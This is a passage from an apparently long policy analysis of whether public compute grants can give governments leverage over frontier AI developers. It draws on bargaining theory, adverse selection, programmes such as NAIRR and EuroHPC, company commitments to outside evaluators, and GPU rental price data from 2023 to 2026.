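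Governments lost influence over computing even as they spent more on it, because companies' revenue from other customers grew faster. Federal research money at IBM, government chip purchases and Pentagon software spending all rose for years during this decline. Public AI capacity has likewise grown more slowly than private capacity since 2019.

### How far the comparison applies to AI

SAGE is a poor guide to what public compute can do, because the government funded it before there was a commercial market. That funding paid for factories and experience that IBM could not yet have financed from sales to businesses. Time on a public cluster would not give a frontier developer an advantage comparable to the one IBM gained by learning to mass-produce memory. VHSIC and SEMATECH are closer parallels, because the government contributed modest sums to both after companies had found other sources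 of money.

Governments would also find it harder to check whether AI developers met their conditions. In earlier decades, the government could inspect a chip to see whether a second supplier had copied it correctly, or test whether a computer could run COBOL. Much of what people now want from AI developers, such as careful testing before a model's release, would happen mostly on private machines. A government laboratory that lends chips to a developer would have trouble checking what happens on the developer's own machines.

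A government that supplies chips may, in one respect, have more leverage than governments had as buyers in the 1970s. Chip makers then could build more factories as commercial orders came in, so losing one customer mattered less and less, whereas AI developers are still short of chips.

Supercomputing may seem a more hopeful precedent, because the weapons laboratories went on specifying and buying the fastest machines, including the Control Data 6600 and the Cray-1, after IBM had become a commercial giant. In 1972 the federal government bought more than 40% of the computers in the highest performance class, but a far smaller share of computers overall. Its share of the highest class had fallen to about 13% by 1980, but that class included machines less advanced than supercomputers, and the government remained a much bigger customer for supercomputers themselves.

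The laboratories kept their influence because few businesses wanted such machines, so a company that built them had to heed the laboratories. By contrast, companies are now the main buyers of large AI clusters. A government could still dominate a specialised field, such as computers for simulating nuclear weapons. But it would have little competition there because frontier developers do not need those machines, so it could not use them to bargain with the developers.

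## When does a conditional offer change what a developer does?

How strict a condition a frontier developer will accept in return for a government's chips depends on how much the chips would save it and how much complying would cost.

### The acceptance rule

A company that looks only at its own finances accepts an offer when the computing time is worth more to it than the condition costs:

(d × p − g) × H > C

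- H is the number of GPU-hours on offer. One chip running for a full year provides 8,760.
- p is the price per GPU-hour at the developer's next best source, usually a cloud company.
- g is what the government charges per GPU-hour, which is zero if the time is free.
- d is a discount for anything that makes an hour on the public machine less useful than a rented one. If the developer would swap ten public hours for seven rented ones, d is 0.7.
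- C is the cost of the condition, including delays and lost sales, but only the part that the developer would not have borne anyway.

The formula uses the rental price because that is what the developer saves by accepting the offer. A training run may eventually earn ten times what the chips cost to rent, but a developer that can rent them elsewhere will earn that money with or without the government. The earnings matter only when the developer can't rent chips elsewhere.

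One reason for the discount is that developers write their software for particular chips and the connections between them, so their engineers would have to adapt it to a machine that a laboratory bought for other work. Another is that users of a shared system apply for time and wait their turn, and a training run that starts three months late may be of little use to a company with a release date.

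Developers also worry about secrecy, because their code and model parameters would sit on a machine that other people run. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, gives some idea of how much secrecy matters to them. Anthropic showed METR's staff internal evidence of how far AI was speeding up its research, then redacted most of what they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Since Anthropic let a few trusted outsiders see material it would not publish, a government cluster with vetted staff might reveal little that a developer wants kept secret, whereas a duty to publish could reveal a great deal.

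A percentage discount is a poor measure of the loss from a leaked training method, because the leak does the same damage whether the developer used 1,000 public chips or 50,000. For a small grant, the damage could exceed the value of all the computing time.

### What 5,000 chips are worth

Rental prices vary with the chip, the contract and the market, but suppose a chip costs $2.50 an hour. Renting one for a year would then cost $21,900, and renting 5,000, roughly the size of the NAIRR pilot, would cost about $110 million. Anthropic spent that much on short-term compute every two days in the third quarter of 2026.

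A condition might cost the developer $1 billion a year, about a week's sales for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion. To offset that, a government would have to provide about 46,000 chips free for the whole year. That is slightly more than the capacity of El Capitan, a supercomputer at a US government weapons laboratory, and the hardware would cost about $1.6 billion at the price xAI paid for Colossus. If the rental price doubled from $2.50 to $5 per chip-hour, about 23,000 chips would be enough.

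The government needs more chips if public hours are worth less to the developer than rented ones, or if it charges for them. It needs 46,000 chips if the hours are free and as good as rented ones, and 65,000 if they are free but worth only 70% as much. If the hours are as good as rented ones but the government charges half the market price, it needs 91,000. If they are worth 70% as much and the government also charges half the market price, the developer gains only 50 cents an hour, and the government needs about 228,000.

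Many conditions would cost less than $1 billion a year. Governments might plausibly ask for independent evaluation of models, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives a rough idea of its price. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for it. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, which is about what free use of 9,000 chips would be worth. A government with 5,000 chips could not have covered that cost even if it had given Anthropic free use of all of them.

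A condition that is trivial for one recipient can be ruinous for another. Suppose a government offers free use of chips for a year to recipients that publish their training methods. A university group might get 100 chips, which would rent for $2.2 million. The group could not afford that, so without the offer it would run a smaller project or none. It would readily accept, because it would have published its methods anyway.

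A government might offer a startup 500 chips, worth $11 million. The startup could rent chips instead, but it would spend its investors' money faster. If those investors are paying for its unpublished methods, it would probably refuse a condition that it publish them, though it might well agree to $1 million of safety testing instead.

A frontier developer would refuse an offer of 5,000 chips if it had to publish its methods in return. The chips would save it $110 million, less than 0.2% of what Anthropic owes its computing suppliers and landlords for the coming year, while publishing its methods could cost it billions.

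### How bargaining changes the terms

The acceptance rule gives the strictest terms a government could get. A developer that knows how badly the government wants a deal may hold out for lighter terms, and economists have a well-developed theory of how such negotiations end.

The standard starting point is a bargaining formula that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the deal that gives the largest product when the two parties' gains over their fallbacks, meaning what each would get without a deal, are multiplied together. When the parties are dividing money and neither minds risk, each gets its fallback plus half of what is left after both fallbacks are subtracted. If two people are dividing $100, and one has a fallback of $20 while the other has none, the first gets $60 and the second gets $40.

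The result depends on what counts as the fallback. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) studies two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one they want to settle because delay is costly, and in the other because the talks might break down. Both models lead to Nash's formula when the cost of delay or the risk of breakdown is small, but the right fallback differs between them. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains that in the delay model it is what each party receives while the talks continue, and in the breakdown model it is what each receives if something outside their control ends the talks.

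An outside option is what a party gets by choosing to leave, and it differs from both fallbacks. It changes the split only when it is better than what the party would get by staying. Otherwise the other side can ignore a threat to leave, because leaving would hurt the party that made it. When the option is better, the other side has to match it but has no reason to offer more. Economists call this the outside option principle. In the $100 example, the right to leave and collect $20 makes no difference, since each party can expect $50 by staying. The right to leave and collect $70 raises that party's share to $70.

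Suppose a developer could earn $300 million from a year's use of 5,000 chips, before paying for them. A government offers it the chips for free, and the two negotiate over the condition attached. Assume that every dollar the condition costs the developer is worth a dollar to the government, that both are equally patient, and that neither gains anything while they negotiate. The table shows the cost to the developer, in millions of dollars, of the condition they would agree on. The last column uses the older method, which puts the outside option into Nash's formula as if it were the fallback.

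| Rental price per GPU-hour | Developer's profit if it leaves and rents | Condition under the outside option principle | Condition under the older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 190 | 110 | 55 |
| $5.00 | 81 | 150 | 110 |
| No chips to rent | 0 | 150 | 150 |

At a rental price of $2.50, the developer can make $190 million by renting, which is more than half of the $300 million. The government has to leave it that much, so it can impose a condition costing up to $110 million, which equals the rent saved. At $5, the acceptance rule would allow a condition costing $219 million. But renting would now leave the developer with less than half of the $300 million, so its threat to rent instead no longer affects the bargain. The two split the $300 million evenly, and the condition costs $150 million. Doubling the price therefore less than doubles the cost of the condition the government can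 impose, unless it can get the developer to accept the full $219 million.

A government might make its offer final by publishing fixed terms and refusing to negotiate, as many public programmes do with researchers. But Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein doubt that "final" offers are often final, because the other side will ignore an ultimatum if carrying it out would hurt whoever issued it. For example, a minister who has already told the press that a famous developer is coming would find it hard to send the company away.

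The developer's position is stronger if it can rent chips by the month while it negotiates. It then receives those chips during the delay, so they count as its fallback and the figures in the last column apply. The government has alternatives too. If it thought the same chips would be worth $160 million if universities used them, it would turn down the $110 million condition.

### Evidence from the laboratory

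In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the outside option principle on people bargaining in a laboratory. The principle predicts that improving a bargainer's outside option has no effect on their share unless they would do better by leaving. The results fitted this prediction better than that of the conventional method, which treats the outside option as the fallback and so predicts that any improvement in it raises the bargainer's share.

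Later experiments have produced less clear results. Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied four factors at once, including the outside options and the chance that the talks would be cut off. The theory's predictions mostly failed, and bargainers without an outside option demanded more than predicted. Still, the results tended to move in the expected direction.

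The right to leave a negotiation can affect what people demand even when leaving pays nothing, although under the outside option principle it should have no effect. In *Gaming with Fairness*, Zwick and Mak describe an experiment in which pairs divided $20, and each round of talks cost one player $2 and the other 10 cents. In some games either player could quit, which left both with nothing and still liable for their costs so far. By the third game, when low-cost players moved first, the top quarter of their opening demands began at $18 without the right to quit and at $14 with it. High-cost players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

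*How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) found conditions in which people do bargain almost as the theory predicts. Subjects did a dull task to earn their fallbacks, the amounts they would receive without a deal. About a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was worth more than half of the sum to be divided, so an even split would have left that person worse off than no deal. Some pairs made a single demand each, simultaneously, while others could exchange proposals until time ran out. According to Nash's formula, an extra dollar of fallback should bring a bargainer 50 cents more. Most subjects got less than that because they were drawn to an even split. Only those who could negotiate freely, in games where one fallback exceeded half the sum, used their position almost fully.

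This experiment tested fallbacks rather than the right to leave, but a frontier developer is in much the same position. It negotiates freely, can usually do well without the government, and has hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Zwick and Mak argue that people care less about fairness as it becomes more expensive, so the theory probably describes companies better than it describes students dividing $20.

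### Conditions a developer would meet anyway

C includes only the extra cost of meeting a condition, so it is zero if the developer would have done what the condition requires anyway. A developer's acceptance of such a condition is no evidence that the government has leverage. The recent agreements between AI developers and outside evaluators are a good test, because a government might have wanted to make such agreements a condition of using its chips.

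In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan 2026) reported on September 12 that he had committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026).

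The White House became involved later that month. On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight.

Anthropic let in a team from METR in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's September commitment and the accord as background to the decision. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On November 16, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI presented the programme as a way of meeting its commitments under the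 accord.

Public compute does not appear to have played any part. Both companies had promised to admit evaluators before the accord existed, and neither cited a grant of computing time in its explanation. The only compute in these arrangements came from OpenAI, which agreed to supply Apollo Research with what it needed for its tests.

If a government had offered Anthropic 5,000 chips in October on condition that it admit evaluators, the offer would not have changed what the company did, because it had committed a month earlier to admitting them.

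A government could still have asked for more than Anthropic had offered. Anthropic can redact METR's findings, and Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. A government could have set a condition that stopped Anthropic from revoking METR's access or limited the redactions. That would also have been a bigger concession for Anthropic, because the redacted evidence was what it thought might help competitors.

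OpenAI's case is different because the company delivered less than Altman had promised. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than his pledge of employee-level access. Transluce's part lasts six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, with limits on what they can see, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). A condition that held OpenAI to the original pledge would have had some effect, even though Altman had already made that pledge in public. A condition's effect should be measured against what the company would actually have done without it, which may be less than the company said it would do.

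### When competitors accept the same condition

So far C has been a fixed number, but for many conditions it depends on what other developers do. If only one company agrees to spend an extra month testing every model, its customers may move to competitors that release sooner. If all of them agree, they keep roughly the same market positions, and each bears only the cost of testing and of starting sales later.

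Suppose a condition directly costs each developer $200 million a year, and a developer that accepts alone also loses $800 million of business. At $2.50 per chip-hour, a government would need to offer 46,000 free chips to persuade one developer to accept alone. If five accepted together, each would need only about 9,000, so the same 46,000 chips would be enough for all five.

Getting all five to accept is hard, however. Once four have agreed, the fifth can refuse and take some of their customers, which may be worth more to it than 9,000 chips. The government could make the offer take effect only if all five sign, but then any one developer can block it. Some developers may also be in other countries. A law has an advantage because it can impose the cost on every company in the market at once.

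Conditions about openness work in a similar way. A developer that publishes its training methods when others don't helps its competitors and gets nothing in return, but if all developers publish, each also learns from the others. The most advanced company would still lose out because it would reveal more than it learned, and it is probably the one whose conduct the government most wants to change.

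Anthropic made a commitment to evaluators before any competitor had agreed to the same, so a developer will sometimes accept a condition before its competitors do. But Anthropic kept the right to redact information that competitors could use, which removed much of the competitive disadvantage of going first.

### Goodwill and the threat of regulation

One objection to the acceptance rule is that developers want other things besides cheap compute, including a good reputation with customers and staff, the trust of officials, and a lower chance of stricter laws. A developer might therefore accept a condition that costs far more than the compute is worth, even though the rule predicts a refusal.

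Six companies accepted the commitments in the White House accord without getting any public compute in return. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House of the need to build public confidence in AI, and that the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Gaining public goodwill and avoiding regulation were both plausible reasons to sign.

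If these motives are worth B to a developer, it accepts when the value of the compute plus B exceeds C. B adds to the leverage of public compute only if the developer can't get it without taking the chips. The six signatories got B without any chips. If a company can earn the same goodwill by accepting the same terms at a White House meeting, offering free chips as well adds only the value of the chips.

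A modest grant could still change a close decision. If a condition costs the developer $200 million and accepting it brings goodwill that the developer values at $150 million, about 2,300 free chips would cover the remaining $50 million. Goodwill would still account for three-quarters of the developer's expected benefit. The grant changes the decision only if the developer would refuse the condition without the chips, with everything else unchanged.

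Developers also seem to accept only fairly mild conditions in return for goodwill. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". In December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported that the pledge was voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. A company that can choose how to earn goodwill will look for a way that demands little of it. To get a developer to accept a condition it would much rather avoid, a government needs either a credible threat of regulation or far more chips than any public programme has offered to a single company.

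## Who accepts the conditions, and who stays away?

When a government tightens the conditions for using its computers, it also changes who applies. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains the mechanism, called adverse selection, using used cars. Suppose half the used cars in a town are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, and only the sellers know which are which. Buyers will offer no more than the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so buyers are left with the $4,000 cars. A strict condition on public compute has the same effect as the low price, because the applicants with the best alternatives are the first to leave.

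The comparison is imperfect because officials can distinguish OpenAI from a chemistry department and write separate terms for each. But they can't easily tell which of two similar companies would have tested its models anyway, so they would offer both the same terms.

### Three applicants, two conditions

Suppose a government offers free computing time to a university group, a startup and a frontier developer under one of two conditions. The lighter condition requires an outside safety test of any model the recipient trains on the public machine. The stricter one requires a test of every model the recipient releases that year, and each test must be finished before release. The table values computing time at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and the costs of the conditions are invented.

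| Applicant | GPU-hours offered | Value | Cost of lighter condition | Cost of stricter condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | 50,000 | $125,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Startup | 1 million | $2.5 million | $200,000 | $4 million |
| Frontier developer | 44 million | $110 million | $5 million | $500 million |

All three accept the lighter condition, but only the university group accepts the stricter one. It has no other models to release, so the stricter condition requires nothing more of it. Under that condition, the government would therefore test a small research model that poses little of the risk it was worried about.

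The lighter condition has a different weakness. A frontier developer could use the public machine for minor experiments and train its leading model on its own chips, which the condition doesn't cover. The government would then have all three recipients signed up without testing the model it most wanted to test.

### Who uses the public machines

The US programme, NAIRR, is led by the National Science Foundation and has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students since 2024, according to the foundation's progress report, *NAIRR at 2 years*. The five projects the report highlights are all academic, and include a model that identifies farm pests and another that helps plan cervical cancer treatment.

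Frontier developers are missing from that list partly because eligibility rules exclude them. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* describes one call for proposals that was open to universities, non-profits, public agencies, and startups and small businesses with federal grants. Frontier developers' absence is therefore weak evidence of whether NAIRR's conditions would have put them off.

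The allocations are small by industry standards. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) includes a sample request for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus some time on another type of chip. The GPU-hours are equivalent to about six chips running for a year, and OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have supplied them in under two minutes. Another example requests $16,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model. These are teaching examples rather than averages, so they show only the rough scale. Applicants can wait up to three months for a decision, and the organisers may cut a request to fit the available capacity.

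EuroHPC, the European programme, is larger and admits more kinds of company. By January 2026 it had awarded 145 million node-hours to 2,334 projects, or about 62,000 each on average, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update* (2026). A node is one server. Even if every project had used servers with AI chips, at about four chips per server, the average award would be some 240,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 27 chips running for a year. Award sizes vary widely, since EuroHPC also has a category for extremely large projects.

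Those totals don't separate companies from universities, but the access rules limit how much companies can get. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy* (2025) sets aside up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time for industrial AI and up to 25% for AI in science. Host countries control the rest of the time on each machine. Under EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, a startup can get approval in four working days for up to 50,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to keep 23 chips busy for that period. Larger projects go through a panel of experts and can last up to a year.

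Britain's AI Research Resource also serves mainly academics, along with what Davies and Vipra call selected industry partners. INCITE, the US Department of Energy's programme, awards much bigger blocks of time on machines such as Frontier, and it accepts companies. Most of its users come from universities and national laboratories, and they ask for more time than it can grant. But General Electric has used INCITE to simulate turbines. The company sells turbines rather than simulations, so it can publish much of its research without giving away its product.

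### Has a leading model come from a public machine?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have never reported training a leading model on a public research machine. The biggest models trained on such machines have mostly come from academic projects. In 2025, for example, two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on about 15 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so Apertus needed about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, around a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which was released two years earlier. The Swiss team published the model, its data and its methods, as the project intended.

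The closest thing to an exception is Mistral, a French developer founded in 2023. When it released its first model that September, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, and the cloud company CoreWeave. The model had only seven billion parameters, and anyone could download it. Five months later, Mistral offered its much more capable Mistral Large only as a paid service, including through Microsoft. In 2025 it announced a data center near Paris with 18,000 Nvidia chips. Interface, a think tank, uses Mistral to illustrate that frontier language-model companies often end up with private infrastructure because they need extremely large, specialised systems.

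Mistral later published some of its larger models too, so it had not permanently abandoned openness. But when it made those decisions, it had private chips and EuroHPC had nothing left to withhold from it.

Silo AI, a Finnish company, trained language models with the University of Turku on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland that uses AMD chips. AMD bought the company in 2024 for about $665 million. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, won time on LUMI through a European Commission competition. Science|Business' *Commission proposes ‘artificial intelligence factories’* described the competition as giving four startups access to a supercomputer. In 2025 Tilde released an open model for European languages, including many that the big developers serve poorly.

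Three companies are too few to show what usually happens to startups that take public compute, but successful ones have a practical reason to leave. A company with paying customers has to run its models around the clock for years, and EuroHPC's largest industrial allocations last a year at most. The conditions are therefore least likely to keep applying to the startups with the best chance of becoming important.

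### What the publication rule deters

EuroHPC has long let companies choose between secrecy and free computing. EuroHPC JU (2021) let them use its research allocations if they published the results, and planned a separate pay-per-use service for commercial work. A company that chose to pay showed that it valued secrecy more than the fee. Offering this choice partly solves Akerlof's problem, because applicants' choices reveal something about them.

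Large companies can still get free research access if they publish their results, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The terms for startups have become easier, and they can now use the industrial AI track free of charge under EuroHPC JU's 2025 access policy. AI Factory users generally take on much lighter obligations than a duty to publish. They promise to acknowledge the machine in any related publications, help with events and file a final report, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*.

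To attract more startups, EuroHPC offered them a track with lighter terms. This fits the view that a publication rule deters companies whose methods are their main asset, but the evidence is only suggestive because EuroHPC also made access faster and added expert support. Companies also had complaints that dropping the publication rule would not have fixed. ETP4HPC's *Industrial HPC Usage in Europe*, a draft from an industry association, lists complicated contracts, liability, intellectual property, and billing that didn't suit business customers.

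The penalties also work best on users who expect to come back. According to guidance from the University of Stuttgart, a group that fails to file its final report may lose the right to submit future proposals, and the ban can cover every member of the group. That could seriously harm academics who rely on EuroHPC year after year, but it would matter little to a startup that has just raised enough money to rent its own cluster.

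### When companies supply the state

NAIRR relies on donations from companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Dahan's *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (2026) also lists Microsoft and IBM as providers. Voltage Park, a smaller cloud company, promised one million H100 hours, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. That equals 114 chips running for a year, and would rent for $2.5 million at $2.50 an hour. Five federally supported machines on Dahan's list together have 1,360 chips of the same generation.

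Nvidia, Amazon and Google appear on the same list under the heading "On Pause", as they did in September 2025. Dahan gives no reason for the pause, which may be temporary.

Providers also help decide which resources each project gets. After outside reviewers approve a proposal, a committee with a representative from every provider matches it to a machine or service. Researchers who want only government machines can ask the organisers to hide their proposals from the companies. A newer scheme, Deep Partnerships, lets companies work directly with projects that interest them. Michael and Middelkoop note that expectations and deadlines vary by partner.

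This doesn't mean that donors control American academic research. The federal machines would still exist without them, and companies have ordinary reasons to donate, such as introducing future customers to their products. But if officials imposed terms that Anthropic or OpenAI disliked, either company could withdraw its donation. Congress may make the arrangement more permanent. A bill reintroduced in March 2025 would write NAIRR into law and explicitly allow it to accept private donations, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*.

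### Who joins voluntary programmes?

The best evidence on which companies accept optional obligations comes from environmental policy, because US factories have to report their toxic emissions whether or not they join a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare companies that joined with companies that stayed out.

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The agency measured cuts from 1988, so a company could get credit for reductions it had made before the programme existed. In *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon (1999) studied chemical companies and found that the programme reduced releases, after allowing for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't.

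Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2006) came to a less favourable conclusion in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?* Two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and the law already required companies to phase them out, so some of the programme's apparent success came from that law. Once she excluded those two, she found no reduction in most industries that she could credit to the programme.

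Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own code of conduct, improved more slowly than other chemical companies. The code had no serious penalties at the time, so a company could enjoy the reputation of membership without doing much to earn it.

These results complicate the prediction that a safety condition will attract careful developers and deter careless ones. The prediction should hold if somebody checks compliance and punishes failure. If nobody does, a careless developer can join and change almost nothing, and it may be especially keen to do so because it has the most to gain from looking responsible. To find out whether its condition works, a government would have to compare recipients with similar companies that didn't take part. That is harder for AI than for toxic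 chemicals, because developers that stay out may not report what they do.

### The case for conditions on small users

Because most recipients are small, a government can influence many academics and startups for what it would cost to tempt a single frontier developer. Giving 500 startups 50,000 GPU-hours each would take computing time that rents for $62.5 million, a little over half the value of lending 5,000 chips to one company for a year. A startup with few alternatives might accept safety testing or better record-keeping in exchange for its $125,000 of computing, and those practices are easier to adopt before a company has thousands of employees and established routines.

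Public programmes can also build up the science of testing. The NAIRR Pilot's instructions for its first call, in 2024, gave priority to research on safe and trustworthy AI, including evaluation, interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and resistance to attack. The priority has since broadened, but the programme still funds such work. NSF describes a team at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette that tested whether attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code without the user noticing. A project at Northeastern University lets researchers examine the internal computations of large language models.

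This research can reach frontier developers even if they never use public compute. Academics at Princeton and the University of Chicago released SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software problems, in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic soon reported their models' scores on it. An academic test of dangerous behaviour could spread the same way, and an open-publication rule helps because it lets regulators and outside evaluators use the test too. Some of the 6,000 students who have used NAIRR will go on to work for AI companies, and may bring the habits they learned there.

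I expect most of this influence to come from the computing time and the choice of projects rather than from the conditions. Academics usually want to publish a good test anyway, but they often lack the hardware to develop it. A programme with more applicants than it can serve can favour safety research by choosing those proposals, without asking anyone to accept terms they dislike. Frontier developers can still ignore the results, and they are more likely to adopt a test that helps them sell a model than one that could delay its release.

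Reaching companies early has further limits. Davies and Vipra would like startups to share their trained models, and a shared model stays public after the startup has grown. But a promise to test future models could lapse when the grant ends, unless the contract says otherwise. Some future frontier developers also never go through a stage when a small grant matters. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, had raised $1 billion by September, so $125,000 of free computing would not be worth applying for.

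## How do chip shortages and rental prices change the value of public compute?

Free computing time on a public machine is worth more to a company when renting the same chips is expensive, and worth most when none are available to rent. Rental prices fell for two years after the 2023 shortage, then rose for most of 2026. Early in 2026, many cloud companies had no chips left to rent out.

### The price of an H100

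Several firms publish indexes of chip rental prices, and the figures differ because each firm measures a different kind of rental. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has two indexes for the H100. Its composite index, described in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, combines survey data with an hourly average of prices at hyperscalers, smaller cloud companies and online marketplaces, and gives hyperscalers the most weight. The other index tracks one-year contracts through a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers. SemiAnalysis reports it as a range that excludes the cheapest and most expensive quarters of the market.

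| Period | Composite (dollars per GPU-hour) | One-year contract (dollars per GPU-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | 2.65–3.30 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 5.78 | 2.50–3.10 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | 2.82 | 1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | 2.00–2.70 |

Even during the 2023 shortage, a customer who committed for a year paid about $3 an hour for an H100. The composite was about double the contract price that year, probably because hyperscalers charge high rates to customers without a contract. Amazon still listed the H100 at $6.88 an hour on demand in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

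Until late 2025, cloud companies had chips to spare and competed on price. The middle of the price range for one-year H100 rentals then rose from $1.70 per chip per hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although most of the industry had expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia delivered its next generation of chips, Blackwell. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to demand from coding agents, image and video generators, and freely downloadable models. Memory chips also became so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some cloud companies postponed new clusters.

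The H100's hourly rent then moved unevenly. On Ornn, a trading platform for computing time, it rose from $2.69 in early August to $3.28 on September 7 (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). In mid-October, an index of completed rentals at specialised cloud companies stood at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The index is the better guide to what customers pay because it tracks completed rentals.

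An Nvidia chip released in 2022 cost about as much to rent in late 2026 as it had on a one-year contract in 2023.

### Newer chips and the fall in November

Rents for the Blackwell chips rose faster. Silicon Data, a price-data company, found that the B200, a Blackwell chip, cost 28% more to rent on the spot market in November than in May (钛媒体, *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*). The company combines prices from cloud companies, data centers that house other firms' machines, and private rentals (杨, *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*). Prices rose 22% for one-year contracts and 14% for two-year contracts. The smaller increase for longer contracts suggests that customers expected the shortage to ease.

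In the three months to early December, the hourly price of renting a B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 on Ornn's index and from $5.52 to $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's, according to Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026). EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's successor, the B300, at $10.85 an hour in late November.

By then some prices had started to fall. SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 and the GB300, a version that Nvidia sells in racks of 72, dropped 10% in November. For most contract lengths, this was the first monthly fall on record, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). Much new capacity was due in 2027, including three gigawatts from SpaceX, and a new US export rule had left some data centers looking for new tenants. SpaceX had already cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about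 $15 an hour to $10–12, according to Parekh's *AI* (2026). Even so, B200 rents were far higher in December than in the summer.

### Shortages of chips, buildings and large clusters

SemiAnalysis attributes the chip shortage to limited capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, and to a lack of memory. But supply is growing. According to Parekh, JPMorgan estimated in June that makers would ship 16.3 million AI chips in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, up from 10.1 million in 2025.

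A shortage of powered buildings can continue after the chips arrive. New data centers wait for grid connections and permits, and 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports concern that chip makers may soon deliver more chips than data centers can install. Servers would then sit in warehouses while rents for chips already running stayed high. A government that responded by buying more chips would also need powered data center space to run them.

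Large clusters can be scarce even when working chips are plentiful, because a training run needs thousands of chips in one place at once. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in late 2026 that rents for such clusters were still rising sharply, and that only clusters of under 5,000 chips without fast networking were getting cheaper. Blocks of 1,024 or more chips were hard to get even at a premium, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026).

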